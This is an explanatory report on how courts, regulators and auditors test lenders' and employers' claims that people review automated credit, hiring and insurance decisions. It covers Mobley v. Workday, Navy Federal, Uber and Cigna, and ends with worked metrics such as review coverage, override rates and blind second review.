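The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, partly reversed that ruling on February 9, 2026. Its opinion is attached to Navy Federal Credit Union's (2026) request to the Supreme Court for more time. All three judges agreed that the borrowers could not seek damages as a class because their loans and finances varied too much. Two held that the district judge had acted too early in ruling out a class seeking only a court order or declaration against the practice. They reasoned that if Navy Federal ran everyone's data through a single algorithm, the question of whether that algorithm caused the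 disparity would have one answer for the whole class.

Judge Julius Richardson dissented and gave the loan officers much more weight. He wrote that the complaint did not explain how the officers and the algorithm interacted, and that any disparity might come from individual officers using their discretion differently. The results also varied by product. Navy Federal approved 72% of Black applicants for loans backed by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which suggested a different process from the one for conventional loans. The majority did not discuss the officers' discretion.

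Both opinions started from the complaint's allegations because the judges had nothing else yet. No judge made a finding about whether Navy Federal's officers reviewed applications, or how carefully. The majority acknowledged that discovery might prove the allegations false. According to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Navy Federal Credit Union, Applicant v. Laquita Oliver, et al* (2026), Navy Federal was given until June 9 to ask for a further appeal.

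### When each description helps the lender

The two mortgage cases show why a lender might describe the same process differently from one dispute to the next. A class action needs a question that can be answered for everyone at once. Such a question may well exist if the lender applied one algorithm to everyone, which helped the borrowers suing Navy Federal, but it may not if an underwriter weighed each application individually, which helped Wells Fargo.

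A lender that faces an individual claim of bias has the opposite incentive, which is to show that fixed criteria produced the refusal and that no official's prejudice could have affected it. Navy Federal Credit Union's *Motion to Dismiss* argues, without relying on a loan officer's judgment, that "objective credit criteria" explain the borrowers' outcomes, and cites their refusal letters as proof.

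Stressing discretion also carries a risk, as the Earnest case illustrates. The flexibility that makes a class action hard to bring can look to a regulator like inconsistent treatment, especially if the lender kept no record of why its staff made exceptions. Lenders' incentives are different in Europe, where describing a decision as automatic brings it under the GDPR's restrictions. After SCHUFA, a lender can't avoid those restrictions by pointing to a person's formal decision if that decision draws strongly on a credit bureau's score.

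A lender could hold these positions honestly. Wells Fargo's scorecards may be simple and uniform while its underwriters also exercise judgment, and the bank's declarations made both points. A lender would contradict itself if it told one court that its officers assessed each borrower individually and told another that the same refusals followed automatically from the borrower's numbers. The Wells Fargo and Navy Federal documents don't show a lender doing that. They do suggest asking for the notice of refusal first, because the lender wrote it before knowing which description it would need.

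### Robo-signing: when sworn claims of review were false

The best-known false claims of personal review in American lending concern foreclosures, not loan applications. In many states, a company must go to court before it can take a borrower's home. Mortgage servicers, which collect payments for a loan's owner, supported these cases with affidavits in which an employee swore to personal knowledge of the loan records and confirmed what the borrower owed. Judges relied on the affidavits to rule for the servicer without a trial.

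Around 2010, lawyers for borrowers questioned some of these employees under oath. One, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified to signing about 10,000 documents a month, or about one a minute over roughly 170 working hours, without checking most of the statements in them. The employee also signed without the notary present, although the documents were stamped as if the notary had been there. The press called the practice "robo-signing".

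GMAC suspended evictions and foreclosure sales in 23 states in September 2010, and other large servicers soon announced their own pauses. In February 2012, the five largest servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over robo-signing and other abuses.

The servicers often replied that the underlying facts were right, because most of these borrowers had fallen behind on their payments. That may be true, but the affidavit also included a claim that a particular person had checked the facts, which was false even when the debt was real. A lender with an accurate model could make the same mistake today by telling applicants that an underwriter considered their file when nobody did.

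The comparison is limited because servicers made these statements under oath and in court, while a line in a product brochure carries much less legal weight. But the way the truth came out is relevant to both. The signatures on the affidavits looked normal until someone asked how many the same person had signed that month.

### When loan officers can overrule the model

The evidence is mixed on whether more human judgment would benefit borrowers and lenders. It is hard to collect because nobody finds out whether a refused borrower would have repaid. The most convincing studies therefore assign applications or tools at random.

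Discretion helped in one such experiment. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) worked with a platform whose software assessed credit risk. They gave a randomly chosen group of lenders a slider for adjusting the software's assessment, and this group made better credit decisions than lenders who could not change it. The lenders might have known something about their customers, which is the usual argument for letting a person overrule a model.

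In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2024) found the reverse in car lending. They analyzed a lender that had randomly assigned 140,000 loan applications to either human underwriters or software. The software's loans earned 10.2% more profit per loan. Its advantage was larger for complex loans and riskier borrowers, which are the cases lenders tend to refer to a person. The experiment didn't let underwriters correct the software, so it can't rule out that the two together would do better than either alone. Profit is also the lender's measure of success and doesn't account for borrowers who were wrongly refused.

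For mortgages, the effect of discretion on racial disparities looks smaller than the lawsuits might suggest. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2022) compared lenders' decisions with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems that do not see an applicant's race. Credit scores, debts and similar factors explained most of the racial difference in refusals. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, and risk factors missing from the data accounted for at least some of it. The gap could be much wider at an individual lender, so this national average doesn't settle the claims against Wells Fargo or Navy Federal.

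Loan officers can also influence a decision without formally overruling it. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) covers more than 240,000 applications at a large European bank. The bank calculated its ratings from figures that officers entered, and officers earned more if they made more loans. When an application narrowly failed, some officers entered it again with different figures until it passed. Loans that had needed several attempts defaulted more often than their final ratings implied. A bank that counted only formal overrides would have missed this, but would have found it by counting how many times an officer scored the same applicant.

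## What lawsuits have revealed about claimed human review

In *Mobley v. Workday*, rejected job applicants are suing the company that supplied the hiring software. Derek Mobley brought the case in a federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. Nearly four years later, it has revealed a good deal about how a vendor describes its product under oath but very little about what recruiters did with the applications, because the recruiters work for employers that are not defendants.

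The statements in the case carry different weight. A complaint contains allegations, which a judge assumes are true when deciding whether the case can proceed. A brief contains a party's arguments. Declarations and interrogatory answers (replies to the other side's written questions) are made under oath, although lawyers usually help word them. A ruling settles a legal question, and no ruling in this case has yet decided what happened to any application.

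### What Mobley alleges

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. Judge Rita Lin summarizes his allegations in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. One job was at Hewlett Packard, where he was already a contractor, and he says its requirements matched those of the role he held. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) adds that the rejections have discouraged him from applying to companies that use Workday, because it seems futile.

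The complaint also alleges that applicants can advance only if they get past Workday's screening algorithms. Workday answered that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination laws Mobley relied on did not cover it.

Lin partly rejected that defense in July 2024. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers, and she dismissed the claim that it discriminated on purpose. But she let the disparate impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday one of their traditional functions, rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview.

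At the hearing, Lin had asked about an imaginary vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the employer didn't know, nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be. Human review could miss the problem even if the employer's recruiters carefully read every recommended CV, because the excluded graduates' CVs would not be among them.

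Seyfarth, a law firm that defends employers, commented that the alleged delegation "may not accurately reflect how most employers would characterize" their use of AI tools. Most employers probably would describe it differently, but the ICO doubted similar accounts from many UK employers.

### A rejection at 1:50 a.m.

Mobley alleges that he applied for a customer service job at Unum, an insurer, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He says other rejection emails also arrived outside business hours. Lin wrote that the night-time emails supported "a plausible inference that the decision was automated".

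To help Mobley win, the email would have to support the conclusions that no person considered the application, that Workday's AI rejected it rather than a rule Unum had written, and that the rejection had something to do with race, age or disability. The timing is decent evidence that nobody read the application, weak evidence that AI was responsible, and no evidence of discrimination. Besides the timing, Lin cited the number of rejections and the allegation that Workday had trained its software on biased data.

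Workday (2025) offered another explanation in a brief. Its customers can set knockout rules that reject, for example, anyone who is unwilling to relocate or not authorized to work in the job's location. Workday said that these rules involve no AI. If Unum's form asked whether applicants would relocate and Mobley answered "no", such a rule could have rejected him within the hour, at any time of night, however well qualified he was.

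The brief describes what customers can do with the settings, not what Unum had done. At least four explanations would fit the times that Mobley gives:

| Possible explanation | Did a person consider the application? | Did Workday's AI affect the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Unum's own knockout rule rejected it | No | No |
| The software rejected it because of a score | No | Yes, but Workday denies that its software decides whom to reject |
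| A recruiter rejected a group of low-scoring applicants without opening their files | No, although a person clicked | Yes |
| A recruiter read the application and rejected it | Yes | Possibly, if the recruiter saw a score |

A recruiter could have been working at that hour, since 1:50 a.m. in California is usually 9:50 a.m. in London. Workday complained that four other applicants who joined the case reported late-night rejections without giving their own time zone or the employer's.

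A knockout rule would be a good defense for Workday, because it would make Unum responsible for the rejection. It would not help an employer that had promised applicants human review, because using it to explain the speed of the email would mean admitting that nobody had reviewed the application.

Timing can be evidence against human review but not for it, because employers can delay their rejection emails. An email that arrives at night is weaker evidence than the one from Unum, because a recruiter might reject someone at 3 p.m. and the system might send the notice after midnight. For Unum, Mobley gives the times of both his application and his rejection, so any review must have happened within 55 minutes.

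The number of rejections has become less clear since 2024. According to Workday's brief, Mobley testified that he had no record or memory of being rejected for more than 20 jobs. He also testified that he sometimes left his only relevant experience off his resume, and sometimes the dates of his education so that employers could not work out his age. A careful recruiter or a fair algorithm might have rejected a resume without that experience. The four applicants who had joined him all admitted that they did not meet the requirements of some of the jobs they applied for, and one had been hired by Target after applying through Workday. Workday chose these extracts, but they are sworn testimony from the people suing it.

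### What Workday said under oath

In February 2025, Mobley asked the court to let him notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim, and Workday opposed the request in March, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). Workday supported its opposition with a sworn declaration that describes how customers may review applications. Some may read every application and decide on each one in turn, others may sort applicants into groups and send mass rejection emails, and others may review only candidates recommended by someone they know.

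The declaration describes what customers may do without estimating how many take each approach, but it makes Workday's public statements look incomplete. The company told Fortune (2025), "Our customers maintain full control and human oversight of their hiring process." A customer that reads only referrals has full control, but no person reviews the other applicants. Workday claimed less in its brief, where it said every application is "available to the customer for individualized review". The company also said it stresses to customers the importance of human decision-making but does not encourage any particular method of review.

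The parties also disagreed about whether the software recommends anyone. The complaint quotes Workday's offer on its website to "reduce time to hire by automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Recruiters use "disposition" to mean recording a candidate's outcome, often a rejection. Workday, citing its interrogatory answers, argued that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" whether applicants would succeed in a role. If so, nobody could have been "denied employment recommendations", as Mobley defined the group he wanted to notify.

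The website and the sworn answer are consistent if "automatically dispositioning" refers to rules that employers write themselves. The answer is harder to reconcile with another part of Workday's interrogatory responses, where the company said that a feature called Candidate Skills Match uses AI to extract skills from the job posting and the application. The feature then determines how well the two match and reports results that include "strong", "good", "fair" and "low".

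Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 16, 2025) that Workday had failed to explain why producing these results did not count as recommending or assessing applicants. She also quoted a line on the website about "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". That line could refer to suggesting jobs to people, so the skills match is better evidence.

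Workday seemed to argue that because its AI could not reject an applicant without some participation by the employer, it did not recommend anyone. Lin replied that Mobley's theory was that the AI took part in the decision, "a concept that is broader than auto-rejections". Even if the software never rejected anyone, an applicant it rated "low" might have been denied a recommendation. Under this reasoning, a discrimination claim can survive even if the software does not automatically reject people, a point many vendors stress.

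### The spreadsheet comparison

Workday's brief compared its recruiting product to Microsoft Word, which customers also buy off the shelf and use as they choose. Lin had already considered a similar comparison in 2024. Lin reasoned that if an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and filter out everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the provider of the email program that sent the rejections would be the employer's agent, because their programs would play no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin distinguished Workday from these companies because its tools allegedly use AI to reject some candidates and recommend others.

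In the May 2025 order, she used the same comparison to decide who could join the case. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the applicant and not recommended hiring them. The software must also have either sent that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically. The order excludes applicants whom the software screened using only criteria the employer chose.

This test doesn't depend on whether a person reviewed the application. Suppose two applicants, both aged 55, apply for the same job. The employer's relocation rule rejects the first within seconds, and no person sees the form. The second gets a "low" rating, and a recruiter reads the CV for ten minutes before rejecting it. Only the second applicant can join the case.

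The test makes sense for a case about whether Workday's scores disadvantage older people, since a biased score can influence even a careful reader. Under this test, the court could also let the case proceed without finding out how much weight recruiters gave the scores. Lin applied a lenient standard that required only substantial allegations from Mobley, and Workday could still challenge the group later with more evidence.

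### The fight over who has the data

Workday argued that it could not identify the people to notify because its contracts barred it from looking at applicants' personal data. Lin was not convinced. Workday did not dispute that it hosted the data, and the contracts made an exception for court orders. At the hearing, Workday acknowledged that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, could identify the score an applicant had received.

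The next dispute was about HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024, after Mobley sued. Workday wanted to leave out applicants rated only by HiredScore's features, on the grounds that HiredScore was a separate product built on separate technology. In July 2025, Lin included them and told Workday to propose a timeline for identifying the customers that had enabled those features, according to the trade publication HR Dive.

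The applicants' lawyers then proposed showing people a list of all the employers that had used Workday, so they could identify the ones they had applied to. Workday objected that this would be "unfairly prejudicial" to its customers. HR Dive reported in August that Lin saw some risk of prejudice and instead let Workday give an outside administrator a list of employers that had enabled its AI features, which the administrator would use to check who was eligible. This protected customers from publicity, but applicants would not learn from a public list which employers had used AI to rate them.

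The applicants' lawyers were slow to ask employers for records. They received a customer list on October 7, 2025, but by mid-January they had not subpoenaed any outside company. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that Workday's evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. She postponed their request to represent a class, which had been due two days later. Workday was also still handing over documents, so the delay was not entirely the lawyers' fault. Since nobody had yet demanded the employers' records, it would be unfair to assume that employers were hiding them.

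*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by the lawyers Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), summarizes three further disputes that Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided on May 29, 2026. The applicants wanted the results of Workday's bias tests. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. She also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by stating in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests its software for bias and still withhold the results from people suing over it.

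Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' application data, because the applicants had not shown that Workday had control of it, meaning a legal right to obtain it on demand. The contracts' exception for court orders did not give Workday that right.

Lin had cited the same exception a year earlier as a reason to think Workday could access the data. The two rulings don't strictly conflict, because Lin was considering whether notifying people was feasible and Beeler was considering what Workday had to hand over as evidence. In practice, though, the contract lets Workday release the data under a court order, but the court won't issue one because the contract doesn't give Workday control of the data.

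The applicants could instead ask the employers. They had already subpoenaed some outside companies, but some of those companies told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to work it out together.

The applicants won the third dispute. Beeler ordered Workday to produce its own EEO-1 reports, which break down an employer's workforce by race and sex, and documents from its dealings with the federal office that monitors government contractors. Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring, so the documents might show whether it knew of disparities. They are unlikely to show whether its recruiters opened low-rated applications.

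In March 2026, Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims for age discrimination. The employment lawyer Bussing (2026) explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that Lin dismissed the disability claim of an applicant with cancer and asthma because nobody had alleged that the software could detect either condition. In June, the court again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to Sellers (2026) in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The law firm Duane Morris reports that the court also struck out claims that went beyond the amendments it had allowed the applicants to make.

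### The class motion and Workday's reply

On September 14, 2026, the applicants asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. They allege that Workday's tools disproportionately harm Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past bias. Workday disputes this. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) describes the motion, relying on reporting by Reuters. The applicants again point to rejections that arrived within hours as a sign that software, not a person, had screened them. Workday replies that its customers control how they sort, review and reject applicants.

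The applicants, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. These figures don't show how many applications the AI rated or how many a person read.

Workday filed two documents on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One opposes the class action, and the other asks Judge Lin to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent.

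Wells Fargo benefited from a similar argument about its underwriters' discretion. But like the vendors' contract terms, the argument concerns who had the power to decide, not whether anyone read the applications.

Workday also argues that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. By its count, 112 employers in the applicants' declarations had enabled one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not. If that is right, fewer than one in five of these employers used the disputed AI. Many applicants who suspect that Workday's AI rejected them would then be wrong, though it could still be true that no person read their applications.

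According to Workday, applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people join a lawsuit like this after employers reject or ignore them. Their declarations will mostly describe those two outcomes whatever software the employer used. A proper comparison would measure how often similar applicants succeeded with the feature on and with it off.

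The applicants' own expert is a more serious problem for their case. Workday says the expert did not analyze age, because the discovery data does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the disparities. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could serve as a proxy for age when identifying people to notify. The applicants will need that or a similar proxy to prove that the software disadvantaged older people. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

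### The records that nobody has produced

The best evidence on human review would be employers' records of which applications their recruiters opened, when they opened them and what the screen showed. Lin's 2024 and 2025 orders contain no such records, and neither do the published accounts of the later rulings and filings. Bot Mutiny points out that the November filings don't even establish whether any particular applicant was scored.

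Mobley's choice of defendant is part of the reason. If he had sued Unum, Unum would have had to produce the records it controlled, and a recruiter might have had to testify about that night. Suing the vendor lets one case cover hundreds of employers, but it leaves the people who could describe the review outside the case.

Both sides may be reluctant to find out what the recruiters did. Proof that they read low-rated applications would support Workday's claim that its customers make the decisions, but Workday would have to press those customers for records that might show the opposite. The applicants would benefit from proof that nobody read those applications, but evidence that practices varied widely would help Workday argue that the employers are too different for a class action.

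### Uber: a court that asked for proof

A Dutch court has tested a claim of human review more directly. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems flagged possible fraud. The drivers asked under the GDPR how Uber had made the decisions. Uber answered that the decisions were not solely automated. It said that a specialist team in Kraków investigated the flags and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated anyone.

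A lower court in Amsterdam accepted this account in 2021, but on April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had made automated decisions about drivers it had deactivated. The judges were not persuaded that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deciding.

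Uber's process sounds more thorough than most reviews of job applications, since it required two people from a specialist team to agree. The court wanted evidence that these people had assessed the cases, and Uber did not provide enough. A company can therefore lose if it describes a review procedure but can't show what the reviewers did. The ruling does not establish that Uber's employees approved every flag without thinking.

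The drivers had two advantages over Mobley. They sued the company that employed the reviewers, and European law gave them a right to information about automated decisions. An American applicant with a discrimination claim has to prove that the software caused a disparity, and a poorly documented review doesn't prove that. Uber's decisions also ended existing working relationships, so a court might expect a more careful review of each one than of one job application among 10,000.

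### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per claim

In health insurance, reporters obtained the kind of figure that is missing from *Mobley*. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, March 2023) describes PxDx, a system that flagged claims when a test or procedure did not match the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. A company doctor then signed off on the refusals in batches. Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

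Cigna disputed the report, saying the system sped up payment for routine, low-cost procedures and did not deny anyone care because the patients had already been treated. Policyholders sued in California that July. They relied on the reported figures, which remain allegations in that case.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. The doctors might have approved most refusals instantly and studied a few, but at two minutes per claim they could have read at most 3,000, or 1%, and that would have left no time to click through the rest.

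According to Mobley's complaint, 55 minutes passed between his application and the rejection, which is more than enough time for a recruiter to read a CV. Cigna's figure measures the time its doctors spent on claims. No one has published an equivalent for Unum's recruiters, so the times in the complaint don't support a similar calculation.

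## Which records can show that a review took place

The figure of 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna came from dividing the time doctors spent on decisions by the number of decisions. A buyer can do the same calculation for its own staff, and several better ones, if its software keeps a review log, which is a time-stamped record of which files a reviewer opened, what the screen showed, and what the reviewer decided.

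Advice on logging often starts with overrides, the cases where a reviewer changed the software's output. The ICO's *Human review*, a set of audit controls, asks organizations to log each override and the reason for it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns the EU AI Act into questions for recruitment tools, asks how "override or reversal actions" are "logged and traced". But a list of overrides doesn't show how many files people reviewed. An employer with six entries can't tell whether its recruiters read 90 files or 3,000. The ICO also asks for a log of human review decisions and what the reviewer considered. That broader log is more useful because it can include cases where the reviewer agreed with the software.

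An invented example shows what a buyer could calculate from a full log. An employer receives 5,000 applications, and its tool marks 500 of them green, 1,500 amber and 3,000 red. Recruiters open some of the files, advance six of the red applications and reject the rest. They spend 120 hours in total.

### Review coverage

Review coverage = applications whose file a person opened before the decision ÷ all applications

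| Tool's label | Applications | Files opened | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 500 | 480 | 96% |
| Amber | 1,500 | 600 | 40% |
| Red | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| All | 5,000 | 1,170 | 23.4% |

The overall figure of 23.4% doesn't describe any of the three groups. It can also rise without helping the people most at risk. If the recruiters opened every remaining green and amber file, overall coverage would rise to 41.8%, but 2,910 candidates labelled red would still have been rejected without anyone opening their files. The ICO expects meaningful human involvement for every candidate, so an employer should calculate coverage separately for each label. A lender should do the same for approvals, referrals and refusals.

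A recruiter who rejects 2,000 people on Monday and opens their files on Tuesday, before an audit, has not raised coverage.

Low coverage is strong evidence against a claim that a person reviews every application, but it isn't conclusive, because some recruiters read CVs on paper, in an exported spreadsheet or in a preview that the software doesn't log as an opened file. An investigator should find out how the product displays applications before relying on the figure. High coverage is much weaker evidence that reviews took place, since it shows only that the files were on someone's screen.

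### Time per file

Time available per application = staff minutes ÷ applications

Time per opened file = minutes of activity in opened files ÷ files opened

The employer's 120 hours come to 7,200 minutes, or 1.44 minutes for each of the 5,000 applications. This figure can be calculated from a timesheet and a count of applicants, without a log. If a careful reading takes three minutes, there was time for at most 2,400, so at least 2,600 applications can't have had one.

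If the recruiters spent all 120 hours in the files they opened, the average is about 6.2 minutes per opened file. They could have reached that average by spending 12 minutes on each green file and about two on each of the others, so the median time for each label is more informative than one average.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) states that there is "no ideal time unit" for a review, because the right amount of time depends on the context. A recruiter can confirm in seconds that an applicant lacks a required driving licence, while an underwriter may need an hour to review a self-employed borrower's accounts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software testing, suggests comparing the time reviewers have with the time a competent reviewer needs, which would also work for hiring and lending. An employer can estimate the time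 needed by timing experienced recruiters on ordinary files when nobody is hurrying them.

Recorded review times can rule out a real review when they are very short, as at Cigna, but they can't prove that one took place, because a recruiter may open a file and go to lunch. The software should stop counting after a minute or two without scrolling or typing, though this will undercount the reading time of some people who read slowly and keep still.

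### Override rate

Override rate = outputs that reviewers changed ÷ outputs in a stated group

The recruiters advanced six reds, which is 0.2% of all 3,000 reds and 6.7% of the 90 they opened. The first figure measures how often a red label didn't lead to rejection, and the second measures how often a recruiter who opened a red file disagreed with the label. Recruiters can't agree or disagree with the tool about a file they haven't opened, so the 0.2% doesn't show that they almost always agree with it, though a vendor might cite it as proof. The ambers have no override rate unless the employer says what an amber label recommends.

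The override rate may be low because the product lets reviewers change an output only in certain cases, or doesn't let them correct a CV that the software misread. An override may also have no effect. If reviewers advanced six red-rated candidates and the hiring manager then rejected them all because of that rating, the log would still show six overrides, even though no candidate had benefited. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to alter outcomes.

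Regulators have long been wary of reviewers who nearly always agree with the system. *Automated Decision Making*, a 2019 ICO blog post by Binns and Gallo, repeated the advice that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation. According to the law blog Data Protection Report, the post also said that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the outputs and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" them. These reviewers' decisions may count as solely automated.

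The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, takes a similar view. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers used their own judgment. The Dutch authority calls the number of rejected outputs "a starting point for further investigation". That wording comes from a consultation draft of March 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) announced the authority's guidelines in July.

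Neither the EDPS nor the Dutch authority says what rate of agreement is too high. They could hardly set a single threshold, because it would depend on how often the tool is wrong.

A high override rate is also a poor result. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says an organization should not put a system into production if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly. The ICO likewise says in its draft guidance that if reviewers regularly change decisions that applicants challenge, the system may have a problem.

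Overrides also don't show that a reviewer has made the results fairer. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others from a system without that design. They were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. A buyer that lawfully holds data on applicants' sex or ethnicity can therefore learn more by calculating the override rate for each group.

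### Written reasons

Share of adequate reasons = sampled reasons that pass a stated test ÷ reasons sampled

A sensible test is whether the reviewer's recorded reason cites a relevant fact from the applicant's file that is not in the software's explanation. "Not a strong match" fails because it only repeats the software's label. "Supervised 12 people on night shifts, which the tool missed because the CV says 'team lead'" passes, and anyone with the CV can check it.

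The quality of a reviewer's answer depends partly on the question. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems built on large language models, argues that human review requires source evidence, "a defined verification task" and the authority to act on discrepancies. A recruiter checking whether a CV shows five years of warehouse experience can cite the dates, but a recruiter asked whether 62 is the right score can record little more than agreement.

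The buyer should sample reasons for agreeing with the software as well as for overriding it. If only overrides need a reason, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, and the buyer learns nothing about the rejections. Recruiters won't write thoughtful notes on all 2,994 rejected reds, but even poor notes are informative. If 2,000 of them have the same wording and time stamp, the recruiter almost certainly pasted one reason onto a bulk rejection.

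A specific reason used to be decent evidence that somebody had read the file, but it is weaker now because a language model can write an accurate, detailed reason for a file that no person has opened. People can also supply a plausible reason afterwards, as the employee at Earnest did when guessing why the software had refused an application. The buyer should compare each reason with the log. A note that the recruiter typed two minutes after opening the CV and before seeing the score is much better evidence than one added after the applicant complained.

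### A second reviewer who cannot see the score

To find out what a recruiter would have decided without the software, the employer needs someone to judge the same applicants without seeing their scores. None of the measures described so far can show this.

Agreement rate = files on which both decisions match ÷ files that both reviewers decided

The EDPS distinguishes two ways of using a second reviewer. The second reviewer can see the first decision and confirm or challenge it, or the two can work in parallel without knowing each other's decisions. Only the parallel version produces an independent opinion, and only if the employer also hides the software's score.

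In the invented example, the employer picks 200 of the 3,000 reds at random and gives them to experienced recruiters without the scores or colors. These recruiters advance 16 people, or 8%. At that rate, about 240 of the 3,000 reds would have advanced, compared with the six who actually did.

A different sample of 200 would give a slightly different result. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share advanced and n is the sample size. Here it is 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 200), or about 3.8 percentage points, so the true share is probably between 4.2% and 11.8%, or roughly 130 to 350 people. Another common method, which works better for small percentages, gives about 150 to 380. Even 130 is more than 20 times the number of reds who advanced.

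The figure of 240 is the number of people such recruiters would have advanced, not the number who deserved the job. A recruiter with unlimited interview slots will advance more people than one with 100, so the second reviewers need the same standard as the first. The employer should also mix some greens and ambers into the batch, because recruiters who know that every file is a red have in effect seen the score. If they advance 8% of reds and 60% of greens, the tool is sorting applicants much as they would, but if they advance only 10% of greens, it has barely sorted them.

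An employer can get a high agreement rate without reviewing any files. Suppose the employer had rejected all 200 of the sampled reds. The second reviewers rejected 184 of them, so the two sets of decisions match 92% of the time, but they would match just as often if the employer had rejected every red without opening a file. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance). Here both figures are 92%, so kappa is zero, and the employer's decisions give no evidence that anyone distinguished one red applicant from another.

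The blind sample also helps interpret the earlier override rate. Recruiters who opened a red file advanced 6.7% of the applicants, and the second reviewers advanced 8%. The samples are too small to distinguish these rates statistically. The recruiters may therefore have made fairly independent judgments about the files they opened, in which case the main failure was leaving the other 2,910 closed. This reading is tentative because the recruiters did not choose their 90 files at random and may have opened those with a familiar employer or a colleague's recommendation.

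Second reviewers make mistakes too, and two good recruiters will disagree about some applicants. The employer can measure how often they disagree by having both read some of the same files without scores. Reviewers may also lose skill if they always work with software. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopies in which doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain some of the drop. The Dutch authority suggests regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm, which would help them keep in practice and give the employer more blind decisions to compare.

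The size of the sample matters more than the percentage. The EDPS checklist gives 10% of decision logs as an example sampling rate and says the sample should include both positive and negative outcomes. For 3,000 reds, 10% would be 300 files, which is plenty. For a small employer with 300 reds, it would be 30, and if 8% of the reds were actually worth advancing, about one such sample in 12 would include none of them.

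A sample with no disagreements still leaves some doubt. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses a rule of thumb that the number of clean audits needed to show an error rate is below a given level is about three divided by that level. To show that fewer than 1% of reds deserved to advance, an employer would need about 300 blind reviews in which reviewers advanced no one. A clean sample of 200 would leave open the possibility of a rate of up to 1.5%, or 45 people.

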